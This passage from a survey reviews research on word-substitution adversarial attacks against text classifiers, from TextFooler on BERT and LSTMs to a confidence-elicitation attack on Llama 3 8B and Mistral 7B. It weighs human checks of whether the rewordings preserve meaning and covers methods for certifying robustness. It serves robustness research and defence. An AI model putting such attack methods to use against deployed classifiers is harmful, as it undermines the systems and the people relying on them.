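More pretraining and greater size did not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues took SNLI texts on which TextFooler had fooled BERT and gave them to two large versions of DeBERTa, a later pretrained transformer. The smaller version got 83.2% of them wrong and the larger 86.4%, although both were about 93% accurate on the original pairs. In Jin and colleagues' test, InferSent and ESIM had about half these error rates on texts that fooled BERT. Either DeBERTa shares many of BERT's weaknesses, or the rewording changed the right answer in many pairs, in which case a better model would be marked wrong more often.

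Training on texts altered by the attack helped somewhat. When Jin and colleagues added such texts to BERT's training data, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Li and colleagues got a larger improvement on MNLI, from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only half a point.

Researchers still use these attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tested its defence with TextFooler, PWWS and an attack from 2018 because TextAttack, the library most researchers use for such tests, has little support for newer ones. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) compared an LSTM with BERT again, using BAE, A2T (2021) and their own attack, GAversary. GAversary keeps a population of altered texts, combines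 the most damaging ones and changes more words, for up to 30 rounds. It does not filter these changes by part of speech or sentence similarity.

| Dataset and model | Original | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| MR, BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

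In all six comparisons, BERT kept more accuracy than the LSTM and lost a smaller share of its correct answers. On MR, A2T overturned 29% of BERT's correct answers and 50% of the LSTM's. These results support Jin and colleagues' finding for classification, even though these attacks work quite differently from TextFooler. The damage varied widely between attacks, with the same BERT model's accuracy on MR ranging from 59.8% to 19.5%.

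There is less evidence on newer encoders. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, on a mix of original and altered texts, then tested how well it could tell machine-written text from human text. With synonym replacements, it scored 0.962 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, compared with about 0.998 for simple changes to individual letters. Paraphrasing whole sentences hurt performance more. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the detector caught only about half of the paraphrased machine-written texts. These results provide little evidence about whether ModernBERT understands synonyms, because the task differs from sentiment or entailment and a paraphrase can remove the stylistic traits that a detector looks for.

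*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) attacked two instruction-following language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which classified texts without fine-tuning on the task. Because users of commercial models often can't see the models' probabilities, the attack prompted the model to rate its confidence on a scale from "lowest" to "highest" and kept the word swaps that lowered the rating. It picked at most five words per text at random and took candidate replacements from the same synonym-tuned vectors as TextFooler.

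| Task | Llama 3 8B | Success rate | Mistral 7B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.6 → 72.7 | 19.7% | 87.9 → 71.8 | 17.9% |
| AG News | 61.6 → 43.1 | 30.7% | 66.0 → 40.8 | 38.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 60.2 → 32.7 | 45.7% | 59.9 → 36.2 | 39.3% |

In one example, Llama's rating of a favourable review changed from positive to negative when "a refreshingly serious look" became "a blithely serious heed", a phrase few people would write.

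The success rates on film reviews are far below the 87% that TextFooler achieved against BERT on MR, but this attack was also much weaker. Jin and colleagues' random-word control is a fairer comparison. It changed about three words per MR sentence and overturned 21% of BERT's correct answers, almost the same as Llama's 20% on SST-2 with up to five words changed. The two tests differ in many ways, including the signal that guided the choice of synonym, but they provide no evidence that Llama, with about 70 times as many weights as BERT Base, was much harder to fool.

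Llama's results also depended on the attack. Three earlier methods that didn't use the model's stated confidence succeeded on only 2% to 10% of the same film reviews. Formento and colleagues found that the success rate rose further when the attack could change more words and try more replacements for each, so synonyms can fool Llama 3 8B on at least 20% of these reviews. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and these results don't show how the largest models would do.

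## Whether the attacks preserved meaning

A successful synonym attack counts against a model only if the altered text keeps its original meaning. Jin and colleagues had people check this for TextFooler, and the results suggested that the meaning was mostly preserved. Two later groups asked the question differently and found that most successful attacks had changed the meaning. When one of these groups restricted TextFooler to closer synonyms, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from about 90% to between 5% and 15%.

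### How people rated the altered texts

Jin and colleagues took 100 altered film-review sentences from attacks on the LSTM and 100 altered SNLI examples from attacks on BERT. Two native English speakers compared each one with its original and rated the pair similar (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. People also labelled a shuffled mix of originals and altered versions. They gave an original and its altered version the same label 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI.

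These averages are consistent with a fair number of failures. A score of 0.91 could mean that 9% of the ratings were "dissimilar" or that 18% were "ambiguous", and for SNLI the corresponding figures are 14% and 28%. In one of the failures that Jin and colleagues give as examples, a man who "shows" ransom money to another became a man who "testify" it.

Morris and colleagues objected to asking people how similar two passages are, because passages that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They instead highlighted the changes and asked people to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They used 100 successful attacks on BERT from each of three review datasets and collected ten ratings for each attack.

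TextFooler's average was 3.28, close to "not sure" and well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as a minimum. The older attack by Alzantot and colleagues, run on an LSTM, averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer, so the overall averages are more reliable than the ratings of any one text.

Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts on film reviews, nine of which fooled BERT. In one, "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's label changed from unfavourable to favourable. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and the label changed from favourable to unfavourable. BERT's new labels are reasonable for the new sentences, but they count as errors in the attack. Other swaps were milder, such as "a passable date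 film" becoming "a presentable date film".

The two sets of ratings conflict less than they seem to, because a text's meaning can change while its label stays the same. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but hardly unfavourable. A model that labels the new text unfavourable has made a mistake, and Jin and colleagues' label check rightly counts it as one. But the new text isn't a paraphrase of the original, and for paraphrase the relevant question is whether the meaning was preserved, as Morris and colleagues asked.

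### Stricter rules for the same attack

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. To decide how similar a replacement word had to be to the original, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping them generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.90. The TextFooler settings they compared this with required only 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7.

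With that rule in place, Morris and colleagues generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The similarity scores came from a BERT-based sentence encoder, so this threshold isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's original one, which uses a different encoder. Morris and colleagues also used the grammar checker LanguageTool to reject swaps that introduced errors.

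The table gives the average meaning rating and the attack success rate against BERT, before and after the change.

| Dataset | Meaning rating (1 to 5) | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

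The altered film reviews were also harder to spot under the strict rules. People judging whether a sentence was real or computer-altered were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% under the original rules and 50% for random guessing.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reran both versions of the attack and got similar results. Their BERT model scored 91.9% on IMDB before any attack, 0.6% after the original TextFooler and 84.2% after the strict version. They reported that the strict attack had a success rate of 11% on IMDB and 5% on both AG News and SST-2.

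Most of the fall comes from the rule about words. When Morris and colleagues dropped only that rule, the success rate rose back to 87.1% on IMDB, 74.6% on Yelp and 52.9% on MR. Dropping only the sentence rule gave 45.0%, 22.9% and 28.7%, and dropping only the grammar check changed the rates by about a point or less. On IMDB, a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 therefore did little to stop attacks by itself, probably because changing a single word makes little difference to the vector for a long review.

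Training on the altered texts also hinted that many had the wrong label. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to BERT's film-review training data, each with the label of its original, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 examples from the strict attack raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack, on average over five training runs. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, which Morris and colleagues suspect came from relying on a single run.

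### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues extended the check to four attacks on BERT. For each attack, workers rated 100 individual word swaps shown as bare pairs of words and another 100 shown inside a short fragment of the text. They rated each swap from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
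|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Of the four attacks, BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity rule but the worst ratings, probably because a word can fit the context without meaning the same as the word it replaces.

The ratings depend on the instructions workers receive. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added an explanation and rejected workers who failed test pairs of this kind. Clearer instructions probably made the ratings more accurate, but small differences between surveys are weak evidence because they may come from the instructions.

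An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every swap was acceptable. Write *v* for the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) for the share of successful attacks that change *i* words. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × vⁱ

For TextFooler, *v* is 0.24, so the chance that an attack is valid falls quickly with the number of swaps:

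- one swap: 24%
- two swaps: 0.24² = 5.8%
- three swaps: 0.24³ = 1.4%

Suppose 10% of successful attacks change one word, 15% change two and the rest change three or more. Valid one-word attacks then make up 2.4% of all successful attacks, valid two-word attacks 0.9% and valid attacks with more changes at most 1.0%, about 4.3% in total. Using the actual numbers of changed words, Hauser and colleagues got about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

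The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent and equally likely to be acceptable. But some texts probably contain many words with safe synonyms and others few. If *v* were 0.40 for half of the texts and 0.08 for the other half, the average would still be 0.24, but 8.3% of two-swap attacks and 3.2% of three-swap attacks would be valid. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

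Hauser and colleagues accept that swaps aren't independent, but they argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks. First, people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change is acceptable by itself. Second, all the attacks except PWWS pick the most similar word for the final swap, so the earlier swaps must be worse than average. This second argument works only for attacks with several swaps. A one-word attack has only a final swap, so its chance of being valid should be above 24%, and one-word attacks make up more than half of the valid total in the example above. The true valid share for TextFooler could therefore be several times 4%, though even in the extreme case about three-quarters of its successes would be invalid.

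### Why the filters let bad swaps through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at where the bad substitutions come from. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the sentence uses, although WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", PWWS considers both "commend", which is a possible replacement, and "urge", which is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

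Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps from successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model that sorts news by topic. About 20% of the swaps used a synonym for the right sense of the word, 75% used one for a different sense, and about 4% used another form of the same word. In one altered news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". These figures are approximate because a program identified the word senses, and such programs make mistakes. They are roughly in line with Hauser and colleagues' survey, in which people accepted 13% of PWWS's swaps.

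TextFooler's source looks even worse by this standard. Chiang and Lee found that, among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in its table of vectors, on average only 0.2 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense, and 27 had no relation to the word that they could classify. But WordNet is too strict a test, because it leaves out many words that a reader would accept. People in Hauser and colleagues' survey accepted 24% of the swaps that TextFooler made, and Chiang and Lee did not ask anyone to rate the unclassified words.

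The filters that should remove bad candidates don't work well. Chiang and Lee found that the similarity of word vectors separates synonyms from opposites almost perfectly but is a poor guide to whether a synonym has the right sense. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms did.

Hauser and colleagues found a further problem in TextFooler's sentence filter. Jin and colleagues describe it as comparing the altered text with the original, but the implementation compares each version with the one just before it, so small changes can add up to a large one. Correcting this without changing the thresholds lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.80 for words and 0.90 for sentences lowered it further, to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.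 These thresholds are looser than those of Morris and colleagues, so the fall in success doesn't depend on using the exact values Morris and colleagues chose.

The strict attack's high similarity threshold favours other forms of a word over its synonyms, because the vectors of those other forms tend to be closer to the original word's. In one news item that Chiang and Lee print, "world oil market" became "world oil marketed" and "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted". LanguageTool misses most such errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, it reported about one error per sentence. Morris and colleagues' figure of zero grammatical errors under the strict rules therefore means only that LanguageTool found none. Still, a reader can easily tell what "world oil marketed" is meant to say, and a robust model should handle it too.

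### The valid attacks that remain

BERT sometimes failed even when an attack preserved the meaning of the text. Under the strict attack, changing "film" to "films" made BERT call an unfavourable review favourable, though no reader would judge the review differently because of that change. The title of Hauser and colleagues' paper, *BERT is Robust!*, therefore needs qualification.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the strict rules leave an attack almost no replacement words to try. At a word similarity of 0.90, the average word in the table has only 0.72 permitted replacements. Words with at least one average 2.63, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the words in the table have none. Part-of-speech and sentence rules then remove some of these replacements.

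Even so, Berger and colleagues found errors in BERT with a random search. They went through the words in random order, tried one randomly chosen permitted replacement for each, and kept those that moved the model towards an error. This succeeded on 11.5% of film reviews and 10.1% of SNLI pairs, about half the rate of the best search methods under the same rules. They conclude that the models are "very brittle", because trying a handful of very similar words is often enough to find an error.

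The number of permitted versions matters here, as in the earlier example of a perfect attack. If strict rules allow five versions of each text and the attack succeeds on 10% of texts, the model is right on all five for 90%. With independent errors and looser rules that allowed 200 versions, all with the same meaning and no harder than the first five, it would be right on all of them for only

0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5% of texts

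The success rate would rise from 10% to 98.5% without any change in meaning. The fall from about 90% to 10% in Morris and colleagues' table may therefore have happened partly because the attack had fewer chances to succeed. Only the human ratings show that bad swaps were a large part of the problem. Hauser and colleagues also point out that thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 exclude many swaps that people accepted.

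The choice of permitted replacement words has a large effect on an attack's success rate, even with the same search method. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT on film reviews using three sets of rules. Their widest beam search, which keeps the eight most damaging versions at each step, succeeded on 21.8% of reviews when replacements were close neighbours in the vector table, 65.8% when they were WordNet synonyms and 81.2% when they came from HowNet, another dictionary of meanings. None of these is the true rate for paraphrases, because the first set excludes many good synonyms and the WordNet set includes many words in the wrong sense.

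### Examples that people approved

Another approach is to run attacks under fairly loose rules and have people check the results. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes sentiment and entailment. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, and kept an altered text only if it fooled all three. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of a text's words. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and it went into the test set if at least four of them chose the original label.

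The paper reports that around 90% of the altered texts were invalid or ambiguous, but automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before people saw them, either because they failed to fool the other models or because they changed too many words. Of the texts that people did see, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so people approved roughly a third to a half. This is far above Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 1% to 4%, partly because the workers only had to agree on the label, and a text can keep its label while changing its meaning.

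Before the checks, TextFooler succeeded on 95.4% of the SST-2 film reviews that the models had classified correctly. Counting only altered versions that passed every check, the success rate fell to 9.0%. On MNLI, it fell from 61.5% to 1.6%. The rates after the checks underestimate how often a label-preserving attack can succeed, because the filters also discarded good examples that fooled only one of the models.

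The table gives the average accuracy across tasks of newly fine-tuned models on three kinds of approved examples. It also gives their average scores on the ordinary GLUE tests for comparison. The rewritten sentences have a new grammatical structure.

| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Rewritten sentences | Ordinary GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 42.0% | 45.2% | 44.9% | 85.8 |
| ELECTRA Large | 43.1% | 48.0% | 43.5% | 93.2 |
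| RoBERTa Large | 56.5% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa Large | 65.1% | 68.0% | 57.4% | 92.7 |
| ALBERT XXLarge | 66.7% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 91.9 |

Every attack example had already fooled a BERT model and two RoBERTa-based ones, so these scores don't measure error rates on ordinary paraphrases. The selection also puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage. It explains ELECTRA's low scores less easily, since Wang and colleagues didn't use ELECTRA to choose the examples. ELECTRA scored more than seven points above BERT on ordinary GLUE but was hardly better on the approved attacks, so different pretrained models share at least some weaknesses.

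The paper's overall scores are lower for most models, at 33.7 for BERT Large and 60.9 for DeBERTa Large, the best model tested. These scores combine results on synonym swaps, misspellings, irrelevant added text and difficult questions written by people. The added text and the human-written questions didn't go through the same check by crowd workers, so the figures for each kind of attack are more useful for judging robustness to paraphrase.

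### Whether BERT's lead over LSTMs survives

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5% and an LSTM's to 3.1%, but most of the attacks behind that comparison probably weren't paraphrases. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. used stricter attacks and showed that BERT withstands close synonyms much better than TextFooler's results suggest. An LSTM might too, but they tested the stricter attacks only on BERT, and Adversarial GLUE has no LSTM scores.

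The invalid attacks may have made BERT's lead look smaller than it was. TextFooler had to change more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM, 16.7% against 14.9% on film reviews and 22.0% against 18.6% on AG News, so by Hauser and colleagues' formula, fewer of the attacks on BERT would be valid. And when a swap reverses a review's meaning, as with "hardly memorable" and "just memorable", a model that follows the meaning more closely is more likely to change its answer and be marked wrong. But strict rules could also shrink the lead. If an attack succeeds on only about 10% of texts for either model, most of the difference in accuracy after the attack would have existed before it.

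Two of the studies above ran strict attacks on both BERT and an LSTM, but for other purposes. Yoo, Morris and colleagues were comparing search methods, and Yoo, Jang and colleagues were building a dataset for detecting altered texts. The second paper reports success rates only for BERT, so readers have to get the LSTM's rates from the released data.

The 2026 comparison by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady offers some direct evidence because one of its attacks, A2T, has fairly strict rules. According to Chiang and Lee, A2T requires a similarity of 0.80 for words and 0.90 for sentences, which is looser than Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler but much stricter on words than the original. A2T overturned 29% of BERT's correct answers and 50% of the LSTM's on film reviews, compared with 13% and 15% on AG News. With closer synonyms, BERT was therefore clearly more robust than the LSTM on film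 reviews but only slightly more robust on news topics.

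## Counting how many substitutions change the prediction

A synonym attack stops at the first set of swaps that changes a model's prediction, so its success rate measures how many texts have at least one harmful rewording, but not how many each text has. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured both for a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and BERT Base, using the same replacement words for each model. They finished the work in January 2021 and released it a year later. Their attack changed BERT's prediction on nearly 90% of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly, but for about the same share of reviews, BERT correctly classified more than 90% of randomly chosen rewordings.

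### The space of substitutions

For each replaceable word in a text, Yang and colleagues listed up to five substitutes. They took these from the HowNet dictionary and used word vectors to pick the most similar ones. The substitution space contains every text that results from choosing either the original word or one of its substitutes at each position. A sentence with five replaceable words and five substitutes for each therefore has

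6⁵ = 7,776 versions

including the original. Yang and colleagues describe a model's behaviour on this space with two numbers. The safe radius is the number of swaps within which no combination makes the model give a wrong answer. PR is the share of versions, up to a given number of swaps, that the model classifies correctly. A worst-case test asks whether PR is exactly 1, and an average-case test asks how close to 1 it is.

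Suppose a model is right on 7,775 of the 7,776 versions and fails only when all five words change in one particular way. Its PR is 99.99%, and its safe radius is four because changing four or fewer words never changes the prediction. Someone who picked a version at random would almost never see the error, but a thorough search would find it, and the text would count as a successful attack.

Suppose instead that the model fails whenever two particular substitutes occur together, whatever the other three words are. It then gets 6³ = 216 versions wrong. The safe radius drops to one, but PR is still 97.2%. The attack succeeds in both cases, so its success rate does not distinguish them.

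### Checking every combination of a few swaps

If a text has *m* replaceable words with *v* substitutes each, the number of versions with exactly *r* swaps is

C(m, r) × vʳ

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose *r* words out of *m*. With 50 replaceable words and five substitutes for each, there are 250 versions with one swap, 30,625 with two and about 2.5 million with three. A program can try them all. If none of them changes the prediction, it has certified the text, meaning that it has proved that no permitted change within that radius can fool the model. A failed attack proves no such thing.

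The method is slow for long texts. Certifying an IMDB review against three swaps took an average of 16 minutes for the BiLSTM and 1.8 hours for BERT. Yang and colleagues report no IMDB results for four swaps. The table gives the percentage of texts they could certify in random samples of 200.

| Dataset | Model | One swap | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 64.00% | 42.00% | 28.00% | 22.00% |
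| MR | BERT | 80.00% | 60.00% | 43.50% | 32.50% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 84.41% | 68.01% | 54.50% | – |
| IMDB | BERT | 87.34% | 74.09% | 61.52% | – |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 43.10% | 23.13% | 17.48% | 15.37% |
| SNLI | BERT | 28.57% | 11.99% | 7.63% | 6.42% |

BERT was clearly more robust on MR, the single-sentence film reviews. Its lead on IMDB was small and could be due to chance in samples of this size. On the entailment dataset SNLI, BERT was less robust, and the difference of more than 14 points for a single substitution is too large to be due to chance.

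The three attacks gave the same ranking of BERT and the BiLSTM. Yang and colleagues' attack needs fewer swaps than TextFooler and keeps several promising versions of the text at each step instead of one. It fooled BERT less often than it fooled the BiLSTM on MR (65.0% against 74.4%) and IMDB (89.9% against 98.9%), but more often on SNLI (84.5% against 76.4%). TextFooler and a third attack, given the same substitutes, also fooled BERT more often on SNLI.

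One possible reason is that some swaps in the short SNLI hypotheses changed the correct answer, as TextFooler's swaps could. The BiLSTM may have kept its prediction in such cases only because it failed to detect the change, as the BiLSTMs in the test of opposites mostly did. People would have to check the harmful SNLI swaps to determine how much of BERT's deficit is real.

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, also counted swaps, and compared BERT with an LSTM and a convolutional network. Their program tries all combinations of one word, then of two, and so on, while a separate search looks for a harmful version with as few swaps as possible. If someone interrupts it, it can still report a range for the safe radius. After the one-word stage, the smallest harmful changes it had found averaged the following numbers of words:

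| Dataset | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| IMDB | 3.10 | 4.50 |
| Yelp | 3.58 | 4.12 |
| AG News | 3.76 | 3.67 |

These averages exclude texts for which the search found no version that changed the prediction. Sun and Ruan also capped texts at 100 words for MR and 50 for the other datasets. On average, BERT needed more substitutions than the LSTM on the three review datasets, though the gap was little more than one word at most, and the two were level on news topics.

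### Estimating the share of harmful versions

Exhaustive checking is out of the question when a quarter of the words in a review can change at once. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated PR by sampling. They drew *N* versions at random, all equally likely, and took the share that the model classified correctly. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate can stray from the true value:

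Pr(|estimate − PR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep the chance of an error of ε or more below δ, it is enough to make the right-hand side no larger than δ. Solving for *N* gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Yang and colleagues chose ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, so

N ≥ ln(400) / (2 × 0.025²) = 5.99 / 0.00125 ≈ 4,793

and they drew 5,000 versions of each text. The size of the substitution space doesn't appear in the formula, so 5,000 samples are enough for a review with more versions than anyone could list. The guarantee applies to one text at a time. Among 1,000 texts, about five estimates could be off by more than 0.025.

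Sampling can't replace certification, however. If one version in 10,000 is harmful, 5,000 random draws will miss every harmful version with a probability of 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. An attack can therefore still succeed against a model that scores perfectly on the sample.

On IMDB, 90.66% of reviews had an estimated PR above 0.9 for BERT, and the attack succeeded on 89.9%. Both figures come from random samples of about 1,000 reviews, so at least 80% of reviews must belong to both groups. Some combination of swaps made BERT misclassify each of these reviews, but it classified more than nine out of ten versions correctly.

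On MR, PR was above 0.9 for 79.22% of texts with the BiLSTM and 90.97% with BERT. On the remaining texts, about 21% for the BiLSTM and 9% for BERT, more than about a tenth of the random versions failed. BERT's 90.97% is higher than its ordinary accuracy on MR, 89.60%, so the researchers probably left out texts that the model got wrong from the start. If so, BERT's lead isn't just a result of its higher accuracy.

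Yang and colleagues write that BERT "always presents better robustness performance" on this measure, in all three tasks. For SNLI they support this with a plot and give no figures in the text. The claim sits oddly beside the certification table, where BERT did worse on SNLI, but both can be true. Take two invented models, each tested on 100 texts with 30 possible single swaps per text:

| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
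|---|---|---|
| Texts with no harmful swap | 43 | 29 |
| Harmful swaps in each of the other texts | 10 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Share of all swaps classified correctly | 81% | 93% |

Model A has more texts than Model B in which no single swap changes the prediction, but in its other texts, many more swaps do. BERT's results on SNLI may follow the same pattern as Model B's, with a few substitutes that change the prediction in most sentences. Yang and colleagues' claim that BERT is always more robust "outside the safe regions" is true only on average.

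An exact count shows the same contrast between averages and worst cases. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 training texts from each of two datasets, AG News and MR, and substituted each of the about 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary at every position. This took 197 hours of GPU time for AG News and 115 for MR. They counted a text-word pair as safe if the prediction stayed correct no matter which word in the text was replaced. They found that 90.9% of pairs were safe on AG News and 83.8% on MR.

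Even on MR, the average sentence had nearly 4,900 words that could change the prediction if substituted at some position. An attack that replaced only one word with one of 50 especially damaging words, choosing the most fluent and similar result, succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR sentences. Human annotators judged that 87% and 93% of the altered texts, respectively, kept their original label. Most words in the vocabulary are unrelated to the word they replace, so these results don't measure robustness to paraphrase. They do show, without sampling error, that a model can withstand most substitutions while nearly every text is still vulnerable to at least one.

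### What random synonyms miss

People don't choose among synonyms at random, but Yang and colleagues assume they roughly do in order to link PR to everyday use. Under that assumption, every version in the substitution space is a text that someone might write, and a harmful one is an ordinary error that the attack happened to find. This would explain why BERT does well on real text and badly under attack.

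Yang and colleagues allowed swaps in up to 25% of a text's words, and there are far more versions with many swaps than with few. If all 215 words of an average IMDB review had five substitutes, more than nine in ten of the permitted versions would contain the maximum of 53 swaps. Real reviews have fewer replaceable words, but a typical random version would still contain dozens of changes, whereas the attack needed an average of 4.5 to fool BERT. So PR on IMDB mainly measures whether BERT can still tell a good review from a bad one after heavy and rather clumsy editing. That is a demanding test, but a customer rephrasing the same opinion would rarely change so many words at random.

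Random sampling also ignores context. It can replace "strong" with "powerful" in "strong tea", which a writer wouldn't do. It also treats each occurrence of a word separately, so a review may mix "film" and "movie" where a writer would often have made the same replacement throughout. These unnatural combinations could make PR lower than a model's accuracy on real rewordings.

PR could also be too high, because the substitution space contains only word replacements. People who paraphrase a sentence also reorder clauses, turn active sentences into passive ones, or drop details they consider obvious. On the whole-sentence paraphrases in the dialogue tests, BERT lost about as many points as an LSTM.

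A better average would weight each version X′ by the probability that a person would write it in place of the original X:

Σ P(X′ | X) × [1 if the model is right on X′, otherwise 0]

PR is the special case in which all the permitted versions have equal probability and all others have none. *Text-CRS* (2023), a method for proving robustness, instead samples closer synonyms more often, so that "excellent" replaces "good" more often than "admirable" does. But closeness between word vectors is only a rough guide to what people write. None of these studies estimated the probabilities from actual rewordings, so PR supports a claim about random synonyms. Showing how it applies to ordinary users requires tests on human-approved paraphrases, such as those in PaRTE.

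### Measuring safety as a distance

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, defined the safe radius differently, as a distance between word vectors. A text is safe up to a given distance if the prediction stays the same however the vectors of the chosen words move within that distance. They computed a lower limit on this radius by tracking how far each layer's output could shift, and an upper limit by searching for real words that changed the prediction. In one of their illustrations, the distance from "strange" to "odd" is within the lower limit, so "odd" is a safe replacement.

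The two limits were often far apart. For IMDB reviews with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the lower limit averaged 1.8% of the largest possible distance and the upper limit 95.1%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers recorded the largest possible distance whenever their search found no harmful word. The results are more informative about where a network is weak. LSTMs, unlike convolutional networks, were less robust to changes in the first words of a text than in later ones. Networks were also more robust on longer texts, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to more words contributing to the decision.

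An advantage of a distance over a count of swaps is that it doesn't depend on a list of synonyms. But most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, a network can fail at one of those points and still classify every real substitution correctly. GloVe also places opposites close together, so a small distance doesn't always mean a small change in meaning. La Malfa and colleagues tested only LSTMs and convolutional networks and left attention-based models to future work, so their distances can't be used to compare those networks with BERT.

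### Guarantees for pretrained models

Researchers first proved robustness to many swaps at once for the older networks. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) trained models to withstand every combination of permitted substitutes. The method gives each input number a range wide enough to cover all the substitutes, then calculates the resulting range after each layer. The text is certified if the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of any other label. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method is hard to use on a network as deep as BERT.

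Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, found a way round this by treating the model as a black box. Their system makes many copies of a text, replaces words at random in each one, and returns the label that wins the vote. An attacker who swaps a word changes only which random replacements the system draws from. For each word, Ye and colleagues calculated the smallest overlap *q* between its own set of replacements and the set belonging to any of its synonyms. If an attacker can change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

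Q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L)

where L is the number of words. The text is certified if the winning label is correct and leads the runner-up by more than 2Q. For example, suppose the vote is 95% to 5%, a lead of 0.90. If ten words have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest have complete overlap, Q is 0.40 and the text is certified. With twelve such words, Q is 0.46 and the proof fails.

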